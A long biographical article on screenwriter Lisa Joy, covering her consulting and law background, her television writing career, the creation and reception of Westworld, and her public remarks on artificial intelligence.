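# Lisa Joy's career: consulting, law school, Westworld and Reminiscence

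## Stanford, McKinsey and Harvard Law School, to 2007

Lisa Joy is an American screenwriter, producer and director, best known for *Westworld*, the HBO science fiction series (2016–2022) she created with her husband, the screenwriter Jonathan Nolan. They founded the production company Kilter Films in 2011, according to *Lisa Joy*, a speaker's biography from the Milken Institute. She took her first job in television in 2007, at about thirty, after working in business for several years and earning a law degree.

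A few trade terms come up throughout her career. A spec script is written without a commission, either to sell or to show the writer's ability. Beginners in television often write a sample episode of somebody else's series. A producer who likes the sample may hire the beginner as a staff writer, the entry-level post in the writers' room, which is the group of writers who work on a series. A pilot is the first episode of a proposed series, which a studio makes so that a network can decide whether to order more. The showrunner is the writer-producer in overall charge of a series. Joy compared that post to a film director's in a 2021 interview with Paste, *Lisa Joy Talks Reminiscence, Westworld and the “Modern Mythology” of Sci-Fi*.

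### A household that wanted security

Joy grew up in suburban New Jersey with a Taiwanese mother and an English father. Isaac Feldberg writes in *Westworld's Lisa Joy is breaking the loop with Reminiscence* that the household was culturally Chinese and that Joy started public school before she had learned English. Her parents allowed very little television and, according to Stanford Magazine's *Westworld's Wrangler* (2019), urged their two daughters towards stable, well-paid work.

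Joy's fullest account of these years is *Lisa Joy*, a 2013 interview with her former screenwriting teacher, Scott Myers. She said her parents wanted her to have health insurance and a salary that would one day buy a house, and that medicine or law would satisfy them. She described artistic ambition as something for other families, and told Myers that becoming a working writer had seemed about as feasible as colonising Mars.

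Joy wrote mostly poems. She first heard one on the radio when she was five, and her admissions essay to Stanford was a poem. She graduated in the class of 1999 with a major in English and a minor in Chinese. She concentrated on the modernists and took few creative writing classes, mainly because she was shy. The students sat in a circle, everyone seemed "ferociously intellectual", and she wanted more anonymity before she showed anybody her work. Money was another reason. According to Stanford Magazine, she had loans and nobody else to pay them, so she looked for internships that would teach her about business and technology. She also decided against a doctorate in literature because she thought that always having a critic in her head would make it even harder to produce her own work.

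### Consulting, Universal and the Harvard loan

Joy joined the consulting firm McKinsey & Company when she left Stanford. The firm's profile of her, *Writing as relief*, lists two periods there, 1999 to 2001 and 2005 to 2007. Between the first period and law school, she worked in the corporate strategy group at Universal Studios. Joy gave Myers this order of events, and Feldberg gives the same one. *Writing as relief* instead starts her working life with finance and strategy jobs in the entertainment business, which is hard to reconcile with her joining McKinsey in the year she graduated. The Universal job has no published dates, but it must have come after 2001.

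She took these jobs to pay off student loans while she worked out what to do, and she was content enough with them. They involved a good deal of travel, and the health insurance and pension plan pleased her parents. The training later helped her as a producer, a job that requires knowing what a shooting schedule will allow and where technology might save time. She told Stanford Magazine that some skill with numbers and logic left her freer to push the creative side.

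Law school was another practical choice for Joy. She had become restless, and she argued, in remarks that McKinsey reproduces, that a young woman without an economic safety net needs to understand the systems around her, including the law. She could not have paid for Harvard herself. McKinsey paid, and the arrangement worked as a forgivable loan that would be cancelled if she returned to the firm after graduating and stayed for two years. In the interview with Myers, Joy compared it to indentured servitude. She left very early and had to repay all her student loans "in one fell swoop", which took some begging and borrowing. She gave no figure, and the loans may have included remaining debt from Stanford, so the cost of breaking the Harvard agreement alone is unknown.

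Joy probably attended Harvard from 2004 to 2007, since an American law degree normally takes three years and, according to Stanford Magazine, she was studying for the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, in 2007. McKinsey's dates for her second period at the firm overlap with most of that time. A full-time return in 2005 would explain the overlap, but she would then have served all or nearly all of her two years before resigning and had little to repay, which conflicts with her own account of the debt. The firm may have counted from a summer job or from when it began to support her studies, but this is a guess. *Lisa Joy # 262132*, her entry in the State Bar of California's public list of lawyers, names Harvard as her law school but gives no class year. She most likely graduated and returned to consulting in the summer of 2007.

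### The writing she did on the side

Joy told Myers that she had planned to spend her adult life building financial models during the day and writing little poems in the evening. That plan changed when Nolan, then her boyfriend, gave her Final Draft, the standard screenwriting software. He told her that she worked hard at her job and then stayed up late writing, and that she might find a way to combine the two, though probably not through poetry, which would never pay off her loans.

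Accounts of the gift vary. Joy told Myers that it was a Christmas present and that Nolan, a "starving artist" at the time, bought her the program itself. McKinsey quotes her as saying that she unwrapped a set of brads, the metal fasteners that hold script pages together, and a gift certificate for the software some time before she went to law school. Stanford Magazine also mentions the certificate, and says she received it as she was preparing to leave for Cambridge. A Christmas gift in her last year at Universal would fit the timing in all three accounts.

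She had never read a screenplay. When she tried a few, she found that, like poems, they leave the writer very little room. Once a scene is set in a hallway, the writer has perhaps two lines to show what the hallway looks like and who is walking down it, so each word has to count. She enjoyed working within that limit, but she didn't like the idea of calling herself an aspiring screenwriter in Los Angeles, where so many people do, and told almost nobody.

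The course she chose suited that reticence, because Myers taught screenwriting online for UCLA and she could take his class without leaving her desk or showing her face. Students submitted pages once a week, and he and the others emailed comments over the following days. Joy checked her personal inbox between PowerPoint presentations. Her project was "Spritzy and Blue", an offbeat comedy about an eccentric family, which she worked on for about three years and never quite got right. She later thought it close in sensibility to *Pushing Daisies*, the first series that employed her. Myers says he saw her talent at once, but he told her this years later, after she had become successful.

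At Harvard she wrote at least two more scripts. One, written with a friend named Suzanne Wrubel, made fun of the more ridiculous parts of a Harvard education. The other was a pilot for a legal drama, for which she got course credit. She had signed up for a one-on-one tutorial with Scott Turow, the lawyer and bestselling author of legal thrillers, which required a final paper. She emailed to ask whether she could hand in a script instead, and he answered that he supposed so. She sent it and received a grade, but by her account they never spoke.

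### The *Veronica Mars* script and the telephone call

Her plans changed during the summer she spent studying for the bar exam. She expected to pass, buy a lot of suits, go back to the consulting firm, travel, and write at weekends if she was lucky. That prospect frightened her, so she studied by day and at night wrote a spec episode of *Veronica Mars*, a television drama about a teenage detective, and this time she resolved to send it out. She told Myers that she gave it to a friend, the screenwriter Michael Green, and asked whether it might get her a job as an assistant. Green passed it to Bryan Fuller, the creator of *Pushing Daisies*, a new fantasy comedy at ABC.

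By then she was back at McKinsey and had just started a project for a technology company in San Francisco. Within a week or so, somebody from the series called her during a meeting and told her she had a place on the writing staff, a step above the assistant's post she had hoped for. She asked for time to finish her project, but the caller said the job began the next day. She left the meeting, flew to Los Angeles and resigned.

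That is her longest account, given six years after the event. Other accounts differ on which script it was and who handled it.

| Account | Script | Who passed it on | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | *Veronica Mars* episode, written while studying for the bar | Michael Green | Bryan Fuller |
| Stanford Magazine | *Veronica Mars* episode, written while studying for the bar | A former Stanford classmate | An ABC executive |
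| McKinsey | Her "first proper TV script", written in law school | An old college friend | Bryan Fuller |
| Paste | A spec script, without a title | Michael Green | Bryan Fuller |

The accounts of the script disagree less than the table suggests. Studying for the bar directly follows law school, so "in law school" may loosely refer to the same months. Feldberg also names *Veronica Mars*. Above the Law's *Westworld Co-Creator Keeps Her Law License Active Just in Case* (2016) and the McKinsey profile both call this her first script, which cannot be literally right given "Spritzy and Blue" and the Harvard scripts. Joy told Myers it was the only one she had ever really written, finished and sent out, and sending it out is probably what set it apart from the earlier scripts.

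The evidence for Green as the go-between is better. Joy named him in 2013 and recalled thanking him, after she sold her film script *Reminiscence*, as the first person to pass her résumé to Fuller. Paste's article also credits him. The "old college friend" could be Green, but could also be someone else, since Joy had meant to send the script to several friends in the business and a copy may well have reached ABC by another route. The accounts also differ on smaller details. The wait is one week in one version and two in another, and the notice she asked for varies from a few weeks to a few months. Every version that describes the call includes the demand that she start the next day.

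The call came around the middle of 2007. In Fresh Air's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age* (2016), Nolan said that he and Joy both went on strike a few months after she started, and the Hollywood writers' strike began in November 2007. Joy had no agent, and two days before she joined the writers' room, she had never been in one. When she phoned her mother with the news, she made sure to mention that the job included health insurance.

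### Whether she practised law

Introductions often describe Joy as a lawyer who turned to writing. On the screenwriting podcast *Scriptnotes, Ep 352*, John August (2018) told a live audience that she had come to screenwriting "after practicing law". Joy has encouraged the idea. "I used to be a lawyer," she said on Fresh Air, adding that her mother had asked whether she could write at night and keep doing law during the day. When Myers referred in his interview to a job in a corporate law environment, Joy did not correct him. She told Paste that when people ask her occupation, she still says "lawyer" by reflex because "writer" makes her feel like a poser.

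Joy could not have practised as a California attorney before 15 January 2009, when the State Bar of California admitted her, about a year and a half after she joined *Pushing Daisies*. There is no sign of a licence in another state. Besides passing the exam, applicants in California must satisfy the State Bar of their good character, pass a separate test in professional ethics and take an oath. The reason she was not admitted until 2009 is not public, though she may have put off the paperwork because of her new career in television. The work she describes leaving, with its client project and two-year obligation, is management consulting.

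Joy may have had time to practise law between ABC's cancellation of *Pushing Daisies* in 2008 and her start on her next series, *Burn Notice*, in 2009, but she has mentioned no law firm or client from that period. Her State Bar entry lists administrative law as a practice area, but lawyers supply that information themselves and the State Bar does not check it. She has held a licence since January 2009, so it is accurate to call her a lawyer from then on. The claim that she practised before she wrote for television is almost certainly a mistake, and probably grew out of her own shorthand.

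Her law licence is still active. She told Above the Law that being a lawyer is like holding a key card to a parallel world of rules, and that she likes to make sure the card still works. She told Stanford Magazine that she keeps the licence active because Hollywood might not work out.

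## Television writing and the making of Westworld, 2007–2016

*Pushing Daisies* was a fantasy comedy about a pie-maker named Ned who can bring the dead back to life by touching them. A second touch kills them for good, and if he waits longer than a minute, somebody nearby dies instead. He solves murders by reviving the victims and questioning them. The series began on ABC on 3 October 2007 and ran for 22 episodes, with nine in a first season cut short by the writers' strike and thirteen in a second. ABC cancelled it in November 2008 but did not air the last three episodes until the following summer, which is why some summaries of Joy's career give 2009 as the end of her time on the show.

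### Learning from Bryan Fuller

The job baffled her at first. She told Paste she hadn't known whether the writers would sit and talk or work alone. She found a room of people who stared at a whiteboard all day, drew lines on it and suggested ideas.

Joy has a writing credit on three episodes of *Pushing Daisies*. She wrote the first, "Corpsicle", alone, and it aired on 12 December 2007 as the last episode of the short first season. In it, somebody is killing insurance assessors and leaving them frozen, and the trail leads to a teenager whose insurer has repeatedly refused to pay for a heart transplant. GamesRadar+'s *TV REVIEW Pushing Daisies 1.09 "Corpsicle"* dates the broadcast a day earlier, probably because the series aired a day earlier in Canada than in the United States. In the second season, she devised the story of "Frescorts" and wrote the script with Gretchen J. Berg and Aaron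 Harberts. She also shared the story credit on "Water & Power" with Jim Danger Gray, but Peter Ocko wrote that script.

Joy has said she learned from Fuller to be stubborn about good ideas and to avoid cliché. She told Myers that a good idea can suffer "death by a thousand cuts" if its writer keeps giving way, and that Fuller held on when he knew something was good. She didn't take this as a licence to fight colleagues, who in her experience usually come round once they see what a writer is after, because they want the show to succeed too. She still imagines Fuller, who hated clichés, objecting when she writes one.

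Fuller also directed from the page, which screenwriters are usually taught to avoid. He wrote into the script what the camera sees and how it moves. Joy admitted to Paste that a film director might resent this. In television, where different people often direct different episodes, it helps keep the tone of a series consistent. Joy now writes this way herself and calls it the beginning of storyboarding.

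Another junior writer once took Joy aside and told her not to speak because she was "just a diversity hire". McKinsey says this happened at *Pushing Daisies*, but Joy, as quoted by the firm, says only that it happened early on. She has not named the writer. Joy stayed on good terms with Fuller, and the two later wrote a pilot for the cable channel USA Network, but it did not go ahead.

### *Burn Notice*

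Joy moved to USA Network's *Burn Notice* as a writer in 2009. The show follows a spy whose employers have cut him off without explanation and left him stranded in Miami, where he takes odd jobs for people in trouble. By the time she left in 2011, she had become a co-producer, a title television writers receive as they gain seniority.

She was the only woman on the writing staff. By her account, the show attracted her because it was macho and because people in Hollywood kept saying women couldn't write men or action. Her first script, "The Hunter", was based on a story by Ryan Johnson and aired on 16 July 2009. In it, Ukrainian gunmen chase the hero and a cargo thief through the Everglades.

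It is less clear how much of the series she wrote. The Playlist's *Lisa Joy Talks 'Reminiscence,' The Future Of 'Westworld,' 'Blade Runner' & More* credits her with "a whopping 19 episodes", which is very unlikely. The third season, her first, had sixteen episodes. She wrote one, most of her colleagues wrote two, and even the show's creator, Matt Nix, wrote only three. At that rate, nobody on the staff could have written nineteen in two or three years. The figure probably includes every episode made while she held a staff or producing title.

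Joy learned production on the series. Its writers went to the set for their own episodes and followed them from preparation through filming to editing, which she told Myers few television writers get to do. She had to deal with the crew, stunts, effects and transport, and she thinks people learn this work only by being thrown into it. She also learned to write to a strict length. A network script had about 52 pages, divided into acts by advertisements, so she normally cut anything that looked like a digression. In her view, the drawback was that viewers could feel the next break coming and guess what would happen before it.

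### Kilter Films and the years before *Westworld*

The Milken Institute dates the founding of Kilter Films to 2011, the year Joy's time on *Burn Notice* ended and *Person of Interest*, the crime series Nolan created, began on CBS. Judging only by these dates, the company may well have been started for his work on that show. Joy is not known to have made anything through Kilter before *Westworld*.

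According to McKinsey, Joy also wrote a graphic novel in this period, sold it to a production company and adapted it for television. She discussed a pilot with Bad Robot, the producer and director J.J. Abrams's company, but it went to another studio. She had liked Abrams and his team, and she told Myers that she tends never to let go of people she enjoys working with, so she and Nolan kept looking for something else to bring them.

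### From Crichton's film to an HBO pilot

Michael Crichton wrote and directed the 1973 film *Westworld*. It is set in a Wild West theme park for adults where the robots malfunction, and its best-remembered character is a robot gunslinger played by Yul Brynner. Nolan saw it as a child in England and told Fresh Air that he was still having "nightly panics" about Brynner decades later. Joy had never seen it before she began work on the series.

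Abrams had a longer history with the film. In /Film's *Find Out What 'Westworld' Lets Jonah Nolan Do*, Nolan said that Crichton had talked to Abrams about a remake about two decades earlier, but Abrams couldn't find a way to do it. The producer Jerry Weintraub held the rights. Joy told Myers that Weintraub had long been trying to sell the project as a film, while BroadwayWorld's *HBO Picks Up WESTWORLD Pilot from J.J. Abrams & Jonathan Nolan* (2013) says he had pursued a series for years. Joy's account fits better, since the move to television was Abrams's idea. Bad Robot obtained the rights from Weintraub, who stayed on as a producer, and Abrams proposed a series that would tell the story from the robots' side instead.

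Nolan was already working with Bad Robot on *Person of Interest*, and Abrams called the couple. Joy needed little persuading, and said she understood what the show could be as soon as somebody put the words "Westworld" and "TV show" together. She later told Paste that her condition for adapting an existing title was that they could make something wholly new of it.

Joy says that she and Nolan worked out the world, the characters and the episodes, then went with Abrams to HBO, which told them to "go write the script" and then to "go shoot it." At the end of August 2013, SpoilerTV (2013) carried a report from the trade site Deadline that HBO had given the project a pilot production commitment, one of the biggest the channel had ever made. Such a commitment promises that a pilot will be made, and a network can give it before the script is finished. Joy and Nolan were still writing when Myers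 interviewed her. He labels the conversation 2013 but refers in it to her 2013 projects as last year's, so they probably spoke early in 2014. HBO formally ordered filming later that year, which Dread Central reported along with the casting of Anthony Hopkins and Evan Rachel Wood. The instruction to write therefore seems to match the 2013 commitment, and the instruction to shoot the 2014 order.

The deal made Joy an executive producer alongside Nolan, Abrams, Weintraub and Abrams's colleague Bryan Burk, a big step up from co-producer. Early coverage gave her less prominence than Nolan. SpoilerTV and BroadwayWorld both named Abrams and Nolan at the top of their reports and mentioned Joy further down as Nolan's co-writer. When HBO ordered the full series, JoBlo called it "the Jonathan Nolan adaptation".

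### Six months of planning

The park's robots, called hosts, look human, repeat a set storyline each day, and lose their memories when the staff wipe them. The guests are rich people who pay $40,000 a day to do what they like. Before writing the pilot, Joy and Nolan spent about six months working out how such a place would run, covering the walls of a room with their notes. In *Infinite Westworld* (2018), a live episode of August's podcast Scriptnotes, Joy said she had probably been pregnant at the time. That would put most of the planning in 2013, when she also wrote the film script *Reminiscence*. Pickard (2023), in *The Joy of sci-fi*, says the pilot was written before their first child was born. But Joy already had a baby when she told Myers that they were "writing the pilot now", which is better evidence because she said it at the time.

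Joy and Nolan designed the park before the plot. Sweetwater, a calm and pretty frontier town, is at the centre, and the park becomes wilder, lewder and more violent the further a guest travels from it. Joy called this a soft border. Guests who want a gentle holiday stay near the town, and those who go too far for their taste turn back, so the staff can steer people without fences or instructions. Nolan wanted a park that needed no user manual. He got part of the idea from *Sleep No More*, a New York theatre production in which masked audience members follow the actors around a building and can return to a central bar if they get lost.

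They drew maps and a chart of the company that owns the park, and worked out the daily loops of major and minor hosts. They also planned five more parks around the first and, Nolan said, "didn't tell anyone".

In the 1973 film, a guest's gun will not fire at another guest. Nolan felt that guests would want a stronger sensation, so the series puts the safeguard in the ammunition. A guest who is shot feels an impact and a sting but is not seriously harmed. When reporters asked him about knives, Nolan said he imagined that guests would sign a fairly comprehensive waiver.

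Viewers learn few of these rules directly, because the story follows the hosts, who don't know that they live in a park. Joy admitted on Scriptnotes that she and Nolan could have "slacked off a little bit", since the series took so long to reach some of the places on their maps. Nolan defended the effort because he believes an audience can tell when writers haven't worked out how their world operates, even if nobody on screen explains it. In /Film's *'Westworld' Creators Jonathan Nolan And Lisa Joy*, Joy said they also wanted to be sure they understood the story, and where it could go, before they wrote the first episode. They settled the major turns in the characters' lives in advance and left room between them for suggestions from the actors and other writers.

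Some of Joy's ideas for *Westworld* were older than the HBO deal. She told Myers that the series "dovetailed" with a film script she had been trying to write for about seven years and had never got right, and that she could use many of the script's ideas in the show. If seven years is accurate, she began the script at about the time she entered television. She did not give its title or plot, so it is unclear which parts of *Westworld* came from it. In the same answer, she mentioned her interest in the soul, human appetites, and how new technology changes people's place in the world.

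Joy told Pickard that when she wrote the pilot she was also thinking about the difficulties she had faced as a woman in a male-dominated industry, where she had sometimes felt trapped, alone and "a little gaslit". She said writing Dolores, the rancher's daughter played by Wood, and Maeve, the host played by Thandiwe Newton, helped her get past some of it.

### The pilot and the division of labour

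Nolan was directing the pilot by late August 2014. He filmed on ranches near Los Angeles and in Castle Valley, Utah. He told Farmer in *Art of Darkness* that the director John Ford had gone to Castle Valley when he tired of Monument Valley. The episode reportedly cost about $25 million.

Nolan and Joy had planned to use small visual effects, such as slowing a blink or the movement of a cheek, to make the hosts seem less human. While editing, they found that people watching stopped caring about the characters if the effects went even slightly too far, so they kept the changes very small. Joy was also surprised that some people she spoke to, and liked, saw nothing sad in scenes she considered tragic, because the staff would wipe the hosts and put them back in the park the next day. She told /Film that she and Nolan deliberately adjusted the show to counter that reaction.

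*Westworld* was the first project that the couple wrote together, and they share the credit for the pilot's script. They have never said publicly who wrote which scenes, but both evidently worked on Dolores, the rancher's daughter. Joy speaks of writing her, and in The Mary Sue's *Lisa Joy Is the Heart and Soul of Westworld*, Nolan recalls Joy telling him that he wrote "a really good sassy rancher's daughter", which she confirms. While they were writing *Westworld*, Joy finished her script for *Reminiscence* and sent it to her agent before she let Nolan read it.

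The division of work was clearer outside the script. Nolan directed the pilot and the last episode of the first season, and Joy said on Scriptnotes that she helped with the writers' room and the children while he was directing. Nolan told Fresh Air that writing films had been solitary and that Joy's experience in television had shown him how collaborative the work could be. He said the room can carry a writer along on a bad day. They hired other writers only after the pilot, when the world and most of the first season's plot were already in place.

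HBO ordered the series for 2015 but did not show the first episode until 2 October 2016. Production stopped partway through the first season, which brought some bad press. Nolan explained that he and Joy "needed to catch up, needed to write ahead".

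## Westworld on air and Joy's remarks on AI, 2016–2023

HBO showed 36 episodes of *Westworld* over four seasons, and Joy and Nolan ran the series together throughout. Its first season drew more viewers than that of any earlier HBO series, a record that stood until *The Last of Us* in 2023. The audience shrank with each later season, while the cost of an episode more than doubled.

| Season | Broadcast | Episodes | Average viewers | Reported budget |
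|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October–December 2016 | 10 | 1.8 million | over $88 million |
| 2 | April–June 2018 | 10 | 1.6 million | over $107 million |
| 3 | March–May 2020 | 8 | 0.8 million | over $100 million |
| 4 | June–August 2022 | 8 | 0.3 million | over $160 million |

The viewing figures cover the HBO channel and leave out streaming, which many more people used by 2022, so they exaggerate the decline.

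### Four seasons and a cancellation

The first season stays in the park. Robert Ford (Hopkins), the park's director and co-founder, gives the hosts a software update that lets some of them recover memories the staff have wiped. Late in the season, viewers learn that they have been watching two periods decades apart, and that William, a decent young guest, becomes the sadistic Man in Black. In the finale, Dolores shoots Ford dead in front of the company's investors.

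The second season follows the hosts' revolt and reveals that Delos, the company that owns the park, has secretly recorded its guests to copy their minds. The third season moves to the outside world, where an AI called Rehoboam steers people's lives until Dolores brings it down. By the fourth, the hosts control humanity. In the last episode, humans are close to extinction, and Dolores starts a simulation to find out whether any part of them can be preserved.

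Critics admired the acting, look and music of the first season. From the second season on, they complained more about the scripts, the characters and a plot that was hard to follow. Joy told Farmer in 2017 that the show's density was part of the fun and that caring about the characters mattered more than following every turn. In Winfield's *Shades of grey* (2018), she said that the second season had been more open about its timelines. Winter Is Coming's *After ChatGPT, Westworld creator thinks her show looks “like a documentary”* (2023) expressed a common view of the later seasons, that the show had declined but was recovering in its fourth.

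*Westworld* received 54 Emmy nominations and won nine awards, including best supporting actress in a drama for Newton. Twenty-one of the nominations came in 2018, according to WBUR's *'Westworld' Creators On Season 2, Artificial Intelligence And #MeToo* (2018). Joy and Nolan shared a writing nomination for the first season's finale.

In 2022, Joy said in *Episode 49* of the screenwriting podcast Script Apart that a fifth season, if HBO approved one, would be the last. HBO cancelled the series on 4 November that year and removed it from its streaming service in December. Pickard attributes the decision to budget and ratings, which fits the figures above. In a joint statement, Joy and Nolan said they had been privileged to tell stories about consciousness "before our AI overlords forbid us from doing so."

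In 2018, Joy told Winfield that she had pitched a closing scene for the whole series while writing the pilot, and that she and Nolan still liked it. They presumably never filmed it. When an audience in France asked her about the cancellation, she said that to write in Hollywood is "to intimately know what rejection feels like", according to What to Watch's *Westworld co-creator reflects on the sci-fi series' abrupt ending*.

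### Violence against women

The plot depends on guests mistreating the hosts, and in the first season women suffer much of the worst abuse. Early in the first episode, the Man in Black drags Dolores away, and the scene implies that he rapes her off screen. A series can condemn such acts and still use them to attract viewers. Sam Briger, who interviewed the couple for Fresh Air, suggested that *Westworld* criticised an industry that does this, and Nolan agreed. He said the show raises the question of why people enjoy watching violence at all. In VICE's *How the Creators of ‘Westworld’ Built a Violent World of Robot Cowboys*, he admitted that his position "might be somewhat hypocritical", then said that neither he nor Joy was much interested in portraying sexual violence and that they had not wanted to fetishise it.

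In WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, broadcast in May 2018, Joy said that women were the unexplored territory of the Western. Films had tended to treat them as saints or sinners, virgins or whores, and she wanted to examine that thinking from the female hosts' point of view. Dolores starts as an innocent rancher's daughter and Maeve as the madam of a brothel, which fits the old division almost exactly, and both discover that somebody else wrote those parts for them. Joy also drew on her own experience of a male-dominated industry for the two characters, and she told Pickard that watching Wood and Newton play them gave her a sense of solidarity.

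Some viewers connected the second season with the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment and assault. Joy told WBUR that she and Nolan had finished the scripts and were halfway through production when the movement began, but that they had been aware of the conditions that led to it.

Joy has defended the nudity separately. She told Farmer that the park's technicians keep the hosts naked in the laboratory so that they, the technicians, won't feel bad about patching the hosts up and sending them back. This is a good reason for the nudity in the laboratory scenes, but it doesn't justify the assault in the first episode. Her account of Dolores and Maeve explains why the story starts with their mistreatment, but not how much of it an audience has to see.

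### Memory and the bicameral mind

A host cannot notice that her days are the same if staff wipe her memory each night. The wipes hide old memories without destroying them, and Ford's update gives the hosts small gestures drawn from those memories. Some hosts then begin to recover the full memories. Maeve remembers a daughter from an earlier role, and Dolores remembers earlier versions of her own story. Once they can compare one day with another, they can see that they are living in a loop and start to want something outside it.

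Dolores also hears a voice that guides her. This part of the plot borrows from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in 1976 that people had no awareness of their own thinking until about three thousand years ago. In his account, one half of the brain gave instructions, which the other half heard as the voices of gods and obeyed. Jaynes called this the bicameral, or two-chambered, mind, and believed that consciousness arose when it broke down. In the series, Ford's late partner Arnold designed the hosts to hear their programming as an inner voice, hoping that their own voices would one day replace it. In the first season's finale, "The Bicameral Mind", Dolores realises that the voice she took for Arnold's is her own.

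Little evidence supports Jaynes's historical account. He relied heavily on ancient literature, especially the *Iliad*, whose heroes take orders from gods and seldom reflect on their own thoughts. But a poet can leave reflection out of a poem even if the audience is capable of it, and nobody can test how brains worked three thousand years ago. Joy and Nolan evidently knew about the objection, since in the third episode Bernard, the park's head of programming, says he thought the theory had been debunked. Ford replies that it may still serve as a blueprint for an artificial mind.

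In Conn's *Westworld Op-Ed* (2016), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the theory "hopeless" for robots too, because programmers could much more easily make a robot monitor its own thoughts directly. He still thinks the hosts are obviously sentient, since the show presents them as feeling pain and reasoning about their situation. They lack free will and lasting memory, but many people also lack these to some degree, and no one thinks severe memory loss makes it acceptable to harm a person.

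Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, disagreed about pain. He told Conn that a robot that learns by trial and error might register harm much as a player registers lost points in a computer game, and that any show of suffering would be an illusion. He added that if the staff erased the robot's memory completely each night, it would be as though nothing had happened. Joy had been surprised when early viewers of the series said much the same. Riedl and Chalmers could both be right, because Riedl was talking about machines that engineers might build with known methods, while Chalmers was judging the characters on the screen.

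Joy's interest in the subject was partly about people. She told /Film that the hosts have to ask whether they are living as themselves or as somebody else's idea of them, and that people ask the same thing as teenagers and again in a midlife crisis. Nolan told Farmer that the series reserved hand-held shots in the first season for moments when a host comes alive, and first used one when Maeve abandons her escape and steps off the train.

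### "The Riddle of the Sphinx"

Joy directed for the first time on the fourth episode of the second season, which HBO aired on 13 May 2018. Gina Atwater and Nolan wrote the script. Its question, whether a human mind could live in a host's body, is the reverse of the series' usual one.

While he was dying, James Delos, the founder of the company, paid for research that might save him. He has since died, and a host carrying a copy of his mind lives in what appears to be a comfortable modern apartment, where it exercises, plays records and receives visits from his son-in-law, William. William tests each copy by comparing what it says with a record of what Delos said before. Each copy functions for a while and then breaks down, which William calls a cognitive plateau. After 149 attempts he gives up, having decided that people are meant to die, and leaves the last copy to go mad in its room.

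A copy passes this test if it behaves like the original. The early copies can repeat the expected conversation almost perfectly and still break down later, so matching answers prove very little about a copy's mind. The episode leaves open whether a stable copy would be Delos or only a good imitation of him.

Joy conveyed much of this through staging. She made the apartment circular, so observers could watch Delos from all sides, and filled it with other circles, including a turning record and the wheel of an exercise bike. His morning routine repeats with small changes until viewers recognise he is in a loop, like the hosts in the park. She chose the Rolling Stones song "Play with Fire" for the opening and let Peter Mullan, who played Delos, pick the Roxy Music track he dances to. Her models included *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Andrei Tarkovsky's films.

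The episode was a demanding first assignment, as it runs for 71 minutes and also includes a Western siege and gun battle, captives in a camp, and Bernard's scrambled memories of the laboratory, which Joy filmed in slow motion with a circling camera. She introduced William's daughter on horseback against the setting sun, with her face in shadow until the last moment. About 1.6 million people watched the first broadcast, and 97% of the 41 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Joy later told Pickard that she wanted to direct more but found it hard to direct scripts she had not written.

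### What Joy said about AI in 2016 and 2017

Joy and Nolan usually gave interviews together, and headlines often credit "the creators" with a remark that only one of them made. Their views overlap, but Nolan talked more about technology companies, while Joy talked first about the people who make AI.

Shortly before the premiere, VICE asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and Joy answered that it depended on whether people were good or bad. The answer is unlabelled in the published text, but the layout suggests that it was hers. She called AI "a reflection of its creators" and said that humans had a poor record of empathy with groups they regard as "other", though she was optimistic about the good AI could do.

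In another interview that year, she compared making an AI with raising a child. She said that a machine learns from what people give it, and that much of what it would find on the internet was cats, pornography and gossip, so its makers have a duty to put in good things. She added that computers, like children, may develop minds of their own, and that they ought to become better than the people who made them. The comparison explains the makers' responsibility well but is less reassuring about control, since parents do not expect to control their children forever.

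Asked in Marketplace's *Full interview* in December 2016 whether AI should have rights, Joy said it would depend on how far AI had developed. For her, the lesson of *Westworld* was that humans cannot define life by their own example alone and have to consider behaviour, feelings and other ways of thinking. She thought real machines were still a long way from that point. In the short term, she considered it imperative to begin "setting early boundaries for the development of artificial intelligence", in case progress became exponential. She did not say what the boundaries should be.

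In 2017 Joy told Farmer that AI was improving so fast in some areas that humans had no way to catch up. As an example, she said her car already parallel parked better than she did. She considered it a separate question whether anything like the hosts would ever exist.

### Hacking people, 2018 to 2023

The WBUR interview aired the day after "The Riddle of the Sphinx", when Facebook was being criticized for its handling of users' data. Joy said she worried less about robots that looked human than about people trusting an intelligence without a body and handing over their data in the belief that this had no consequences. Returning to the comparison with parents, she said that if people are like parents to the hosts, the hosts have learned some bad lessons. She thought inventors assume they will always be able to control what they create, and she was not sure anyone should rely on that. Nolan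 called social media a failed "dress rehearsal" for AI and pointed out that no government agency was responsible for regulating it. WBUR repeated the interview in September 2018.

In June the couple spoke at E3, a video game trade show in Los Angeles. The headlines of The Verge's report, *Westworld creator on the future of AI*, quote Nolan as saying that people will be lucky if the future looks like *Westworld* and that they should fear "artificial stupidity". Joy said that humans may be less complex than they believe and are "susceptible to hacks psychologically". She said that anyone with enough data about people can use it to inflame tribal feeling and drown out what they have in common. Later that month she made a similar point to Winfield, calling people simpler and "more manipulable" than they had thought. Nolan went further and called free will an illusion.

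Before the fourth season, Joy told a virtual press day that AI would bring great advances in prosthetic limbs but could also be abused. De Souza reported the event for The Straits Times in *Cast of dystopian series Westworld takes to heart warning about AI*. "Social media is an AI," Joy said, describing it as an algorithm that can hack into people's brains and change their psychology, especially children's. Her use of the term in 2022 was broad and imprecise, because a social network uses AI to choose what to show people but is also a business, an archive and a crowd of users.

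ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the same month HBO cancelled the show. Joy greeted the new chatbots on Twitter with "Welcome to Westworld!" In March 2023 she told Pickard that, when she wrote the series, she had worried less about people hacking machines than about people being hacked. She said this takes only an understanding of people's basic drives, that targeted advertising had already shown how easily it works, and that an AI would not need to be very powerful to affect whole nations. This matches what she had said since 2018. Her 2016 interviews offer less support for her recollection that this was her concern while writing the series. She spoke then mostly about creators and empathy, while Nolan talked to Marketplace about fake news on Facebook.

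She also told Pickard that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, was about to spread through the world. She asked how people would control it, legislate for it, interact with it and put safeguards on it. She had called for these boundaries in 2016, when there was much more time to set them, and she still offered no policy of her own.

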